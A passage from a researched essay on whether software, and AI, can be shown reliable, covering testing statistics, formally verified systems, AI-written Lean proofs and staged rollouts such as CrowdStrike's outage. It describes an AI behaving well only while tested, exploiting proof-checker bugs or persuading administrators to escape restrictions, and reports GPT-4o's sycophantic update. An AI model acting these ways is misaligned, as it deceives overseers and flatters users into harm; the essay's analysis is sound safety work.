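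Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates an earlier belief. If a tester starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it lasts another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000. A tester could claim better odds only by having strong grounds for confidence before the test.

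Finding and fixing faults during testing does not solve this problem, because the remaining faults become steadily harder to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from tests of six small programs, assuming that each repair would keep reducing the failure rate at the same pace. They calculated that meeting their standard for a ten-hour flight would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing for the last fault that had to be fixed alone.

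Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, independently of one another, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million cases and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would allow, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ordinary testing also can't establish that a particular set of versions is independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test the system for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and then overestimate its reliability by a factor of hundreds.

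A good record with earlier products helps less than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced *n* sufficiently reliable programs in *n* attempts. They calculate that someone who began with no opinion of the method should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92 per cent. Even this figure assumes that the new program resembles the old ones, and engineers have no accepted way to measure that resemblance.

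These limits apply to what people can know about a program before using it, not to how reliable it can be. The American telephone network's switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until the outage of January 1990. Airbus airliners have used software-based flight controls very extensively, apparently without a critical failure in the parts protected by different versions of the software. Engineers could not have proved by testing beforehand that either system would be this reliable.

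Faster computers have eased the problem somewhat. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that engineers could now run very long tests on simulated hardware. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They also complained that people thought they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. They had meant only that each amount of evidence supports a particular claim, and that the amount engineers can collect varies between systems. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

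### The probability of perfection

Another route to confidence is to assess the probability that a program is perfect. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) calls a program perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. A perfect program can have small flaws and need not match every detail of its written specification. But a program that matches its specification exactly is imperfect if the specification itself would cause a critical failure.

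Estimating the probability that a program is perfect suits some kinds of evidence better than estimating its failure rate. A careful design review or a mathematical proof gives people reason to think that the program contains no serious fault of a certain kind, and so to raise the probability of perfection, but it does not establish a failure rate such as one failure in a million hours.

The approach is also useful for systems that must last a long time. If a program has a constant failure rate, however small, its chance of surviving without a failure falls every year. But a program with a 90 per cent chance of being perfect has at least a 90 per cent chance of surviving for a century, or for ten, as long as its conditions of use don't change. A high probability of perfection could therefore meet Yampolskiy's demand for a system that stays safe for a hundred years or more.

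Littlewood and Rushby developed the idea for systems with two safety mechanisms, either of which can prevent an accident. They based this on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was perfect, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. A much simpler backup that did not depend on software could also shut down the reactor.

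An accident requires the main system, A, to fail and its backup, B, to be imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B's design is perfect does not depend on what happens to A on a particular day, so the probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1-in-100 chance of being imperfect, the two together fail at most once in 100,000 demands. The failure probabilities of two programs that each fail occasionally cannot be multiplied in this way, because a demand that causes one to fail is more likely to cause the other to fail.

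The calculation needs an allowance for mistakes that affect both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor requires. Such a misunderstanding can cause a failure that no amount of checking against the stated requirements would reveal. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding 1 in 100,000 for mistakes that affect both systems. In the example, this doubles the overall limit to 1 in 50,000, and making B more trustworthy could not bring the limit below 1 in 100,000.

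Clean tests can also raise the probability that a program is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, model how this probability should change as a program keeps running without failure. In a simplified version, the change depends on how often an imperfect program would fail. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that a program is perfect, and that if it isn't, it fails on average once in 1,000 trials. After 3,000 clean trials, the probability of perfection rises to about 95 per cent under Bayes' rule. If an imperfect program would fail only once in a million trials, the same 3,000 trials raise it to 50.1 per cent.

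### Whether one mistake would be enough

The argument about superintelligence includes the premise that an AGI with even one mistake in its alignment will be unaligned. Adams's records are strong evidence that one mistake need not cause failure in ordinary software. The commenter who asked how much alignment would be enough was therefore right to ask what failure rate is tolerable. For an even chance of ten safe years, the answer was 99.981 per cent reliability per day.

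Keeping the risk to about 1 in 5,300 per day isn't especially demanding by the standards of safety engineering. It means about one failure in 126,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability, and the aviation requirement is about 8,000 times stricter. But few people would accept even odds of human extinction. The table gives the daily risk for some other targets, and how much failure-free running would be needed to prove each one under the 3/*n* rule.

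| Target | Highest tolerable daily risk | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 10 safe years | 1 in 5,300 | 43 years |
| 50% chance of 100 safe years | 1 in 53,000 | 432 years |
| 99% chance of 10 safe years | 1 in 363,000 | 2,980 years |
| 99% chance of 100 safe years | 1 in 3.6 million | 29,800 years |

Developers could shorten these times by running many copies at once. A thousand copies could in principle accumulate 43 years of experience in 16 days. But the copies would need to face independent, realistic situations, and a realistic test of a system able to disempower humanity would expose people to the danger the test was meant to rule out.

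The tolerable risk also depends on the alternative. Another commenter in *What are the flaws in this AGI argument?* objected that an AGI might lower other risks to human survival, such as by detecting asteroids. The original poster thought this benefit was very small compared with the danger from an unaligned AGI. Either way, the answer would change the target in the table, but not to zero faults.

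The calculation assumes that each day carries the same small, independent risk. That is reasonable for faults that need an unusual trigger, and deep learning's tolerance of programmers' omissions suggests that many mistakes in an AI system would be harmless or nearly so. Defenders of the premise can reply that Adams's rare faults are the wrong comparison for an error in a system's aims, because the system uses its aims in every decision. A satnav with one wrong junction on its map misleads only the drivers who pass that junction, while a satnav with the wrong destination misleads its driver on every trip. Better route-finding would only take the driver to the wrong place more efficiently, they would say.

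The reply is strong against anyone who hopes that a seriously wrong aim will never affect what a system does. It doesn't show that every error in a system's aims is serious, since a satnav that is ten metres out still gets its driver to the right street. It also creates a difficulty for the pessimist, because by Bishop and Bloomfield's reasoning, people first find the faults that cause failures constantly. A driver heading for the wrong city will probably notice on the first trip, and developers who see an AI system pursuing the wrong goal in every test can correct it before anyone depends on it.

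A pessimist who argues that a constant error would lead to disaster therefore has to explain why testing would not reveal it. A system with the wrong aim might at first behave the same way as one with the right aim. Patriot's clock had a broadly similar error, which was harmless over a few hours of running but not over a hundred. Alternatively, as Yampolskiy suggests, a system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

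In both cases, future use no longer resembles past use, so a low failure rate in testing is a poor guide to later failures. The probability of perfection is more useful, because the system's aims are either good enough or not. If a wrong aim would cause a visible failure in about one trial in 1,000, a few thousand trials without a failure would be very reassuring. But if it would never cause one during testing, a tester who began with even odds that the aims were good enough would still have even odds after a billion trials.

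## Programs proved correct: Paris Métro line 14, seL4 and CompCert

Formal verification means proving, in a form that a machine can check, that a program meets its specification. A mathematical proof can cover every situation, including those no tester would think to try, while a test shows what the program does in only one. Formal verification has produced the strongest counterexamples to the claim that no large program has ever been free of faults at its first use.

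### How to prove a small program correct

Suppose the hospital pump's specification is that it never gives more than 20 doses in a day. The program keeps a count, which starts each day at 0. When the patient presses the button, the program checks whether the count is below 20. If it is, the program gives a dose and adds one to the count. To prove that this program meets its specification, someone has to establish two statements, which specialists call proof obligations:

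- At the start of the day, the count is no more than 20. This is true because the count is 0.
- If the count is no more than 20 before a button press, it is no more than 20 afterwards. A count of 20 does not change, and a count below 20 is at most 19, so adding one gives at most 20.

Together these cover every series of button presses, however long. If the programmer had written "no more than 20" instead of "below 20", the obligation about button presses would be false, because a press at a count of 20 would give a 21st dose. The programmer would then find the fault by looking at why the proof failed.

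Efficient code often looks different from the specification. Suppose the programmer stores the number of doses left instead of the number given. This number starts at 20, and whenever it is not zero, the program gives a dose and subtracts one. To connect the two versions, the programmer proves that doses given plus doses left always equals 20. This is true at the start and stays true because each dose adds one to the number given and subtracts one from the number left. The new version therefore never gives a dose that the original would refuse. This kind of proof is called refinement, and large projects repeat it through several layers, from an abstract description down to the code.

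Each layer adds conditions to prove. If a computer stores the number of doses left in eight bits, 0 minus 1 becomes 255, so the proof must also show that the program never subtracts from zero. Real programs have thousands of such conditions, far too many for people to check reliably. A program called a proof assistant checks every step against a small set of logical rules, and other tools search for the easier proofs automatically.

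A pump that never gives any painkiller also meets the specification of no more than 20 doses, and a machine would accept the proof.

### Paris Métro line 14

Paris opened line 14, its first driverless metro line, in October 1998. The developers used the B method to write its safety-critical software, which runs on the trains and along the track. With this method, programmers refine a specification into code step by step and prove each step correct.

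The developers wrote over 110,000 lines of B models and translated them into 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada, according to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023). Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the B method, put the number of proofs at 27,800, and tools found more than 90% of them without human help. Once the proofs were complete, nobody detected a bug in the software during validation, on-site testing or passenger service. At Microsoft's rate for released software, a program of this length would have had about 43 faults.

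CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes Claude Hennebert, an official of the Paris transport operator, as saying six months before the opening that "the software was almost perfect the first time". His "almost" does not quite fit the claim that nobody found a bug. CLEARSY supplies tools for the B method, and the figures for line 14 also come from the makers of those tools, so an independent fault record would be better evidence. The software may also have contained faults that never showed up. But trains have run on the line for more than 25 years, long enough to expose any fault that often caused failures.

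Line 14 is therefore a good counterexample to the claim about faults, though its 86,000 lines of code are well short of a million. It is not a counterexample to the claim about realistic testing, because engineers tested the software on the real line before it carried passengers. Conditions on a railway are also much easier to predict than those of a nuclear war, and a train can usually stop safely when something goes wrong.

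Developers have since used the method on larger programs. The mailing-list post *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* describes one with 158,000 lines of Ada and 43,610 proof obligations. People had to guide the proofs of only 3.3 per cent of these, which took 4.6 person-months. The post also gives figures for New York's Canarsie Line, whose on-board safety software was longer than all of line 14's. Turning the requirements into a formal specification took 28 person-months, about half of the total. Writing the code, proving it and testing it took nine person-months each.

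### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the computer's hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) described a correctness proof for a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language. Parnas had seen proofs only of much smaller programs.

The abstract specification describes how the kernel should respond to each request from another program, and is about a third as long as the C code. A more detailed specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team proved that the detailed specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the detailed one, much as the pump's programmer connected doses left to doses given. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are statements that must hold before and after every request. "The count is no more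 than 20" is an invariant of the pump.

The proof also covers hostile users. Klein and colleagues let the other programs in their model do anything, so no request, however malicious, can make the kernel depart from its specification. They could do this because a kernel, unlike a missile shield, receives requests only in a fixed set of forms.

The seL4 proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. The team expected a similar proof for another kernel to take six. At that rate per line of code, a million-line program would need roughly 690 person-years, and probably more, because every new feature has to preserve the invariants of all the others.

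Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, students had used the kernel in several projects, and programmers had started adapting it to another type of processor. This work uncovered 16 faults, and the proof uncovered another 144. The total is about 18 per thousand lines, within the range that Microsoft found during in-house testing. Many of the faults were simple typing errors or missing checks, but they could often have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. In one place, for example, the code checked for the wrong value when testing whether a device needed attention.

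In slides, team member Heiser (2009) also reported about 150 faults in the detailed design and another 150 in the specification. About a third of all the faults were therefore in the specification, the description of what the kernel should do. The proof could expose these faults when the specification conflicted with the design or with itself, but not when every layer contained the same misunderstanding.

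The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the C compiler, the assembly code and the 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel were correct. Later work removed some of these assumptions on some types of processor. The seL4 project now has proofs that the compiled machine code behaves as the C code should. It has also proved that the kernel stops programs from altering or learning one another's data without permission, and that a start-up program sets the system up correctly. seL4's *Fact Sheet* gives a total of 1.3 million lines of proof.

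The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a departure from the specification in the verified code since 2009, despite constant testing and more than a decade of real use. This is the project's own account, but anyone can inspect the proofs. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, and in versions for multi-core processors that the proofs did not cover. These discoveries make the verified code's record stronger evidence, because they show that the tests and users could find faults. At McConnell's rates for delivered software, the roughly 10,000 verified lines would have contained between 10 and 250 faults.

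### Random tests of compilers

A faulty compiler can introduce bugs into a correct program. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports the results of running the same tests on CompCert and ten ordinary compilers.

They wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The C standard leaves the meaning of some code undefined, and Csmith avoids such code, so each program has only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their output. If one version printed a different number from the others, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. The method would have missed a mistake that all the compilers shared, but, in contrast to Knight and Leveson's experiment,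 the team never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

In three years the team reported more than 325 faults. Every compiler it tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The table compares CompCert with GCC and LLVM, the two open-source compilers the team tested most. A compiler's front end reads the program, its middle end improves it, and its back end produces instructions for a particular processor.

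| Where the faults were | GCC | LLVM | CompCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Middle end | 49 | 75 | 0 |
| Back end | 17 | 74 | 2 |
| Not classified | 13 | 43 | A handful of crashes |
| Total | 79 | 202 | 8 and the crashes |

The six front-end faults in CompCert were in code that the proof did not cover. One made CompCert treat −1 as greater than 1, apparently because it compared the numbers as if neither could be negative. The two back-end faults came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. One type of instruction had a 16-bit field that could not hold a number below −32,768, but the description omitted this limit, and CompCert put −44,432 in the field. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so the mistake did no harm.

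Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. The team then spent about six processor-years testing the early 2011 version and found no case where it generated wrong code.

The location of the faults is better evidence of relative quality than the totals, which are skewed because GCC and LLVM are much larger compilers and the team did most of its testing on them. Yang and colleagues found faults in the middle end of every other compiler but none in CompCert's middle end, which the proof covered.

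Later research found the same pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) examined the problems found in CompCert up to then, and none was in a verified part. Most were in the last stage, which prints the assembly instructions. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions a rarely used instruction that CompCert printed in the wrong order, and two instructions that overwrote stored values although in the model they left those values unchanged. According to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), engineers now use CompCert in a control platform for nuclear power stations, where they avoid the features that the proof does not cover.

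### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for faults in three research programs that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They read the code, and they ran the programs while duplicating and dropping messages and simulating disk errors. They found 16 bugs.

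Eleven of the bugs were in the code that connects the verified program to the network and the operating system. The designers of one program, Verdi, had assumed that a request always arrives in one piece. On a real network it can arrive in several, which made the server crash. Another program, Chapar, applied a duplicated message twice, so an old value could overwrite a newer one. Nine of the eleven could make servers crash or hang.

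Three bugs were in the verification tools. One tool for IronFleet, the third program, stopped reading the verifier's output too early. If the underlying proof engine crashed, the tool missed the error message and reported that the program had passed. IronFleet also came with incompatible files that made the proof engine crash, so a developer who installed it could have been told that a program full of mistakes had passed.

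The remaining two bugs were in specifications. None of the 16 was in the protocols, the complicated rules that keep the computers in agreement, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking. They also examined known bugs in similar unverified systems and found many in the protocols.

In a mailing-list thread about the study, Derek Jones (2017) objected that this comparison is unfair and wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The study doesn't answer that reasonable question. Nobody knows how many of seL4's faults a team could have found by spending 20 person-years on reviews and tests instead of a proof. Three research prototypes are also a small sample. But their bugs were in much the same places as CompCert's, in parts that the proofs left out or assumed to be correct.

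### Meeting a specification and having the right one

One of the specification bugs concerned repeated requests. If a network delivers a bank transfer twice, the bank should move the money only once. IronFleet's code had this protection, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that the omission was not a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour did not include this property. They had known about the omission, and they added a comment to the code to make it clear. Both groups agreed on what the software did, so a proof could not settle their disagreement about what its users would expect.

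A proof can also rest on assumptions that don't hold on a real computer. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. The mathematics uses exact numbers, but computers round them, and Ilya Mironov showed how an attacker could use the rounding to defeat the protection. Slides from Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof assistant, describe a newer program called SampCert, which has more than 12,000 lines of proof about the procedures that generate the noise. Amazon uses it in one of its data services. The proof still relies on the correctness of the tool that turns the verified program into the version Amazon runs.

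The value of a proof can depend heavily on which requirements it starts from. If JPL's probable explanation for the loss of Mars Polar Lander is right, programmers could have proved its software correct and still lost the lander, because the software requirements were incomplete. An attempt to prove that the software met the requirements for the whole spacecraft would have failed and revealed the omission.

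Verification would probably have helped Ariane 5. To prove that the conversion that failed was safe, someone would have had to write down the highest value it could receive. An engineer could then have compared that limit with the new rocket's trajectory. If the team had reused Ariane 4's limit without checking it, the proof would have been valid only for Ariane 4.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending this approach to AI. They expect AI systems to become at least as critical to safety as the infrastructure that already has to meet high standards. They argue that developers of sufficiently capable systems should have to show that those systems are safe.

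The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a chance of harm below one in a million.

The world model for the hospital pump would have to cover the patient as well as the machine. It might describe how each dose affects breathing, and the specification might be that breathing never falls below a safe rate. This is much closer to what the hospital wants than a limit of 20 doses, but it depends on medical knowledge that may be wrong for a particular patient. The seL4 team needed a model of a processor, which engineers had designed to behave predictably.

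Yudkowsky denies that mathematics could prove a powerful AI safe. The LessWrong commenter who recommended simulation for missile defence thought formal verification would be about as little use for AGI as for testing such a defence. The difficulty Parnas saw in battle software arises here too, because a world model for a superintelligence would have to predict how people, companies and governments respond to a system more capable than they are.

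Supporters can reply that a model can be safe without being accurate. A bridge designer assumes heavier traffic than the bridge will ever carry, and the seL4 team assumed that other programs might do anything. If the proof works for a range of possibilities that includes the real one, the model's other errors don't matter. This reply is good for bridges and kernels but less convincing when a system's effects depend on human choices. A model that allows people to do anything in response to an AI's advice must allow them to start a war, so nobody could use it to prove the advice harmless. A narrower model could support the proof, but only by ruling out some reactions in advance.

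### Proofs written by AI

Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal would need far more proof than people could write at the seL4 project's rate. AI systems have since made proofs much easier to produce. clawdbytes' *When AI writes the software, who verifies it* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim Morrison, who works on Lean. Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, converted the compression library zlib into Lean with little human guidance. The new version passed the library's existing tests. The project also produced a machine-checked proof that compressing and decompressing any data returns the original.

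Users of such a program do not have to trust Claude, because the proof assistant checks every step of the proof regardless of who wrote it. They still have to trust the specification. A program that returned its input unchanged, without compressing anything, would also meet the requirement that the original data be recoverable.

In April 2026 a researcher attacked the verified version with huge numbers of malformed inputs, as described in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Across 105 million runs, the application code had none of the kinds of memory error that attackers commonly exploit, according to jmason.ie's 2026 summary. The researcher, who also used Claude in the search, did find two bugs. One let an attacker disable the program, and it existed because nobody had written a specification that ruled it out. The other was a memory error in Lean's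 runtime, the supporting code that the proofs assumed to be correct.

In a discussion thread started by bumbledraven (2026), a commenter objected to the post's title because neither bug was in the proved code. That is a fair defence of the proof, but an attacker can use a fault in the runtime as easily as one in the program. A claim that software is free of faults has to cover everything the software needs to run.

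Proof assistants can have faults too. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The security firm used the bug to make Lean accept a very short, invalid proof of the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic had announced a Lean proof of the same theorem that was 13 million lines long, 65 times the length of the original seL4 proof. The bug does not show that Anthropic's proof is wrong, but people can't check 13 million lines by reading them, so they depend on Lean. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

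An anonymous post, 0dev's *AI-Assisted Collatz Conjecture Disproof Fails, Exposing Critical Lean 4 Kernel Bug*, reports another case. Somebody working with an AI system seemed to have disproved the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, but the disproof depended on a bug in Lean's kernel. The source is weak, but the account is plausible.

According to the 2022 study of CompCert, researchers were unlikely to hit a bug in a proof checker by accident and believe a false theorem as a result. This is reasonable when people write the proofs, because they usually understand why a theorem should be true. An AI system that tries millions of variations until the checker accepts one is much more likely to reach a false proof, even if nobody intends it to cheat. A system that wanted to deceive its developers would search for bugs in the checker deliberately. Running every important proof through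 several independently written checkers would reduce the risk considerably. The seL4 team's proof assistant, for instance, can export its proofs so that a separate, much simpler program can check them.

### Whether anyone can write a specification of alignment

Even if proofs become easier to produce, someone must still specify what to prove. Line 14's engineers could express safety in terms of trains, distances and speeds. Nobody has written a comparable specification for a system that acts as people want, and people disagree about what they want. Even a seemingly clear rule, such as that the system must never cause a death, needs a mathematically precise definition of "cause". A system that gives medical advice to millions of people will contribute to some deaths and prevent others. A system could also obey the rule by doing nothing.

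Developers train AI models on examples and human judgements partly because they can't write down everything they want, but training doesn't remove the difficulty of specifying it. They could prove that a model scores well on a learned measure of human approval, but that measure would then be the specification, and it might be wrong. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a specification permits a disaster, a perfect proof that the software meets it does not reduce that risk. Littlewood and Rushby allowed 1 in 100,000 for misunderstood requirements at a nuclear reactor, and it would be hard to justify a figure close to that for human values.

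Specifications can improve with testing. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that damages a verified program and checks whether the proof then fails. If the proof still passes, the specification may be missing something. Researchers could do the same for AI by inventing harmful systems and checking that a proposed specification rejects them, which would help with the harms they think of. But even for IronFleet, a well-understood kind of program, the developers and their critics could not agree on whether the specification was complete.

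Developers would also have to update a proof when the system changed. When the seL4 team altered how the kernel replies to messages, the change affected less than five per cent of the code, but proving the kernel again took about a person-year. A superintelligence that learns and modifies itself, as Yampolskiy describes, would need a new proof after every change that affected the old one. AI might make this practical by writing the proofs. Developers could also require the system to produce a proof before making each change, and they would then rely on the proof checker and the original specification.

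Developers can specify some narrower properties. They could run an AI system on a verified kernel and prove that the system cannot write to certain files or use a network connection without permission. Such a proof would rule out many software faults that the system might otherwise exploit to escape its restrictions. It would not rule out the system persuading an administrator to grant permission, because the kernel's specification allows administrators to grant it.

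## Staged rollout: the CrowdStrike update and AI model releases

Few developers prove their programs correct. Most release software that still contains faults, and many limit the damage with a staged rollout. They install a new version on a small share of machines, watch how it behaves, and install it more widely only if nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, they restore the old version. By the time most users receive the program, other people have already tried it in real conditions.

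### What an early group can reveal

Suppose a fault causes a visible failure on a share *p* of all machines, and a developer installs the program on *n* machines chosen at random. The chance that they all run normally is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a fault hits every machine, an early group of one machine is enough to reveal it, but if it hits one machine in a million, an early group of 10,000 has only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it.

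| Share of machines the fault affects | Early group of 100 | Early group of 10,000 | Early group of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

Faults that get past the early group usually affect few machines. If 10,000 machines run without a failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident, by the 3/*n* rule, that a fault affects fewer than 3 machines in 10,000, or fewer than 2,400 out of 8 million. For most software, the developer can tolerate that many failures and correct the fault in the next version.

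The formula assumes that the early machines are typical, that the fault appears while the developer is monitoring them, and that somebody recognises the failure. If people report only a share *d* of the failures, *p* × *d* replaces *p*. Suppose a fault affects 1 user in 100, and 1 in 1,000 of those affected complains. In an early group of 10,000, about 100 people will have the problem, but the chance of receiving at least one complaint is about 10 per cent.

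### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024 one of its updates crashed more than eight million Windows machines around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a list that was one item too short.

CrowdStrike's sensor, a program on each customer's machine, compares activity there with patterns that the company sends over the internet. Because the patterns are sent as data, the company can react to a new kind of attack without changing the sensor's code. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of pattern for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. The type's definition had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

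For several months this did no harm, because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new patterns, one of which had a specific entry in that field. When Windows next reported a message between programs, the sensor looked for a 21st value and read past the end of the list. Part of the sensor runs inside the Windows kernel, so the error crashed the whole machine.

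CrowdStrike trusted the new patterns because of tests from March, a program that validates each new pattern, and the success of earlier patterns of the same type, according to a statement quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. But the 12 automated test cases and the earlier patterns all had a wildcard in the 21st field, and the pattern in the March stress test matched any value. The validation program was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. More checks of this kind would not have helped much, because none of them tested whether the sensor supplied the 21st value.

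CrowdStrike already released the sensor's code in stages, starting with its own employees' computers, but it did not stage the release of patterns, which it classed as configuration data rather than code. The mismatched code had therefore presumably gone through a staged rollout when nothing yet used the 21st field. CrowdStrike did not use a staged rollout for the data that exposed the mismatch.

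Even a tiny early group would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Windows programs exchange messages constantly, so nearly every machine that loaded the new file would have crashed soon afterwards. Even if only one machine in ten had crashed, an early group of 100 machines would have had a 99.997 per cent chance of at least one crash.

The faulty file was available from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. In those 78 minutes it reached, on average, more than 100,000 of the affected machines a minute. CrowdStrike then withdrew the file, but that did not fix the machines that had already crashed, which TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes as stuck in reboot loops. The sensor's driver loads early when Windows starts, so a machine with the bad file usually crashed again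 before it could download a good one. An update to Viking 1 had likewise disabled the equipment needed to receive a correction.

The computers, unlike Viking, were within reach, but in most cases somebody had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of its Windows sensors were online again by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, ten days after the update. The number online ordinarily varies by about 1 per cent from week to week.

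CrowdStrike has since begun releasing patterns in stages. Each new pattern goes first to a "canary" group of machines, then to successively larger groups. The company collects data after each stage before continuing, and withdraws the pattern if there is a problem. Customers can also choose when and where to accept updates. The company also corrected the sensor's code so that it supplies 21 values and checks the length of the list before reading from it.

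The patterns respond to attacks that may already be under way, and staging leaves customers outside the early rings without them for longer. That is probably one reason security companies have been tempted to send such updates to everyone at once.

The sensor had been running on customers' machines long before the crash, but every update creates a new first use, even when it contains only data. A program updated every week therefore has many more chances to fail than the phrase "works the first time" implies, though the developer can keep each failure small by releasing updates in stages.

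### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A staged release can also fail when the early group likes the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it also supported delusions.

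OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before the release. Automated tests on fixed sets of questions generally gave good results. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, and a comparison of their ratings and habits with those of other users suggested that they liked it. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for flattery, and none of the tests required before release measured it.

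OpenAI released the update even though a few testers were uneasy about it, as the figures were favourable. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". But nobody has published how often testers have felt uneasy about a model that then caused no trouble, so it is hard to say how much weight their impressions deserved at the time.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI spent the weekend studying early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

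OpenAI traced the flattery to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them used ratings from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as a training signal. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI believes that the changes together also weakened another signal that had limited flattery. The trial with users relied partly on the same buttons, so a model trained to earn approval was likely to do well in it.

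A larger trial would not have solved this. With ten times as many users, OpenAI would have had even stronger evidence that people liked the new version. In the formula, *d* was close to zero, even though nearly everyone in the early group may have encountered the fault. Flattery is also hard to recognise from a single conversation. Someone whose business plan receives high praise may conclude that the plan is good. The pattern probably became obvious only when large numbers of people compared their answers.

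OpenAI could withdraw its update much more easily than CrowdStrike because ChatGPT runs on servers that OpenAI controls, so it did not have to repair the devices of 500 million users. Developers who publish a model for anyone to download cannot do this because they cannot take back the copies. Withdrawing the update also did not undo whatever people had done on the model's advice over those four or five days.

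Afterwards the company added tests for flattery and said that behaviour problems could block future releases even when the metrics were good. It also planned an optional early trial in which users could give direct feedback. It acknowledged that its tests would not catch every problem and that some would appear only in real use.

### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI held back

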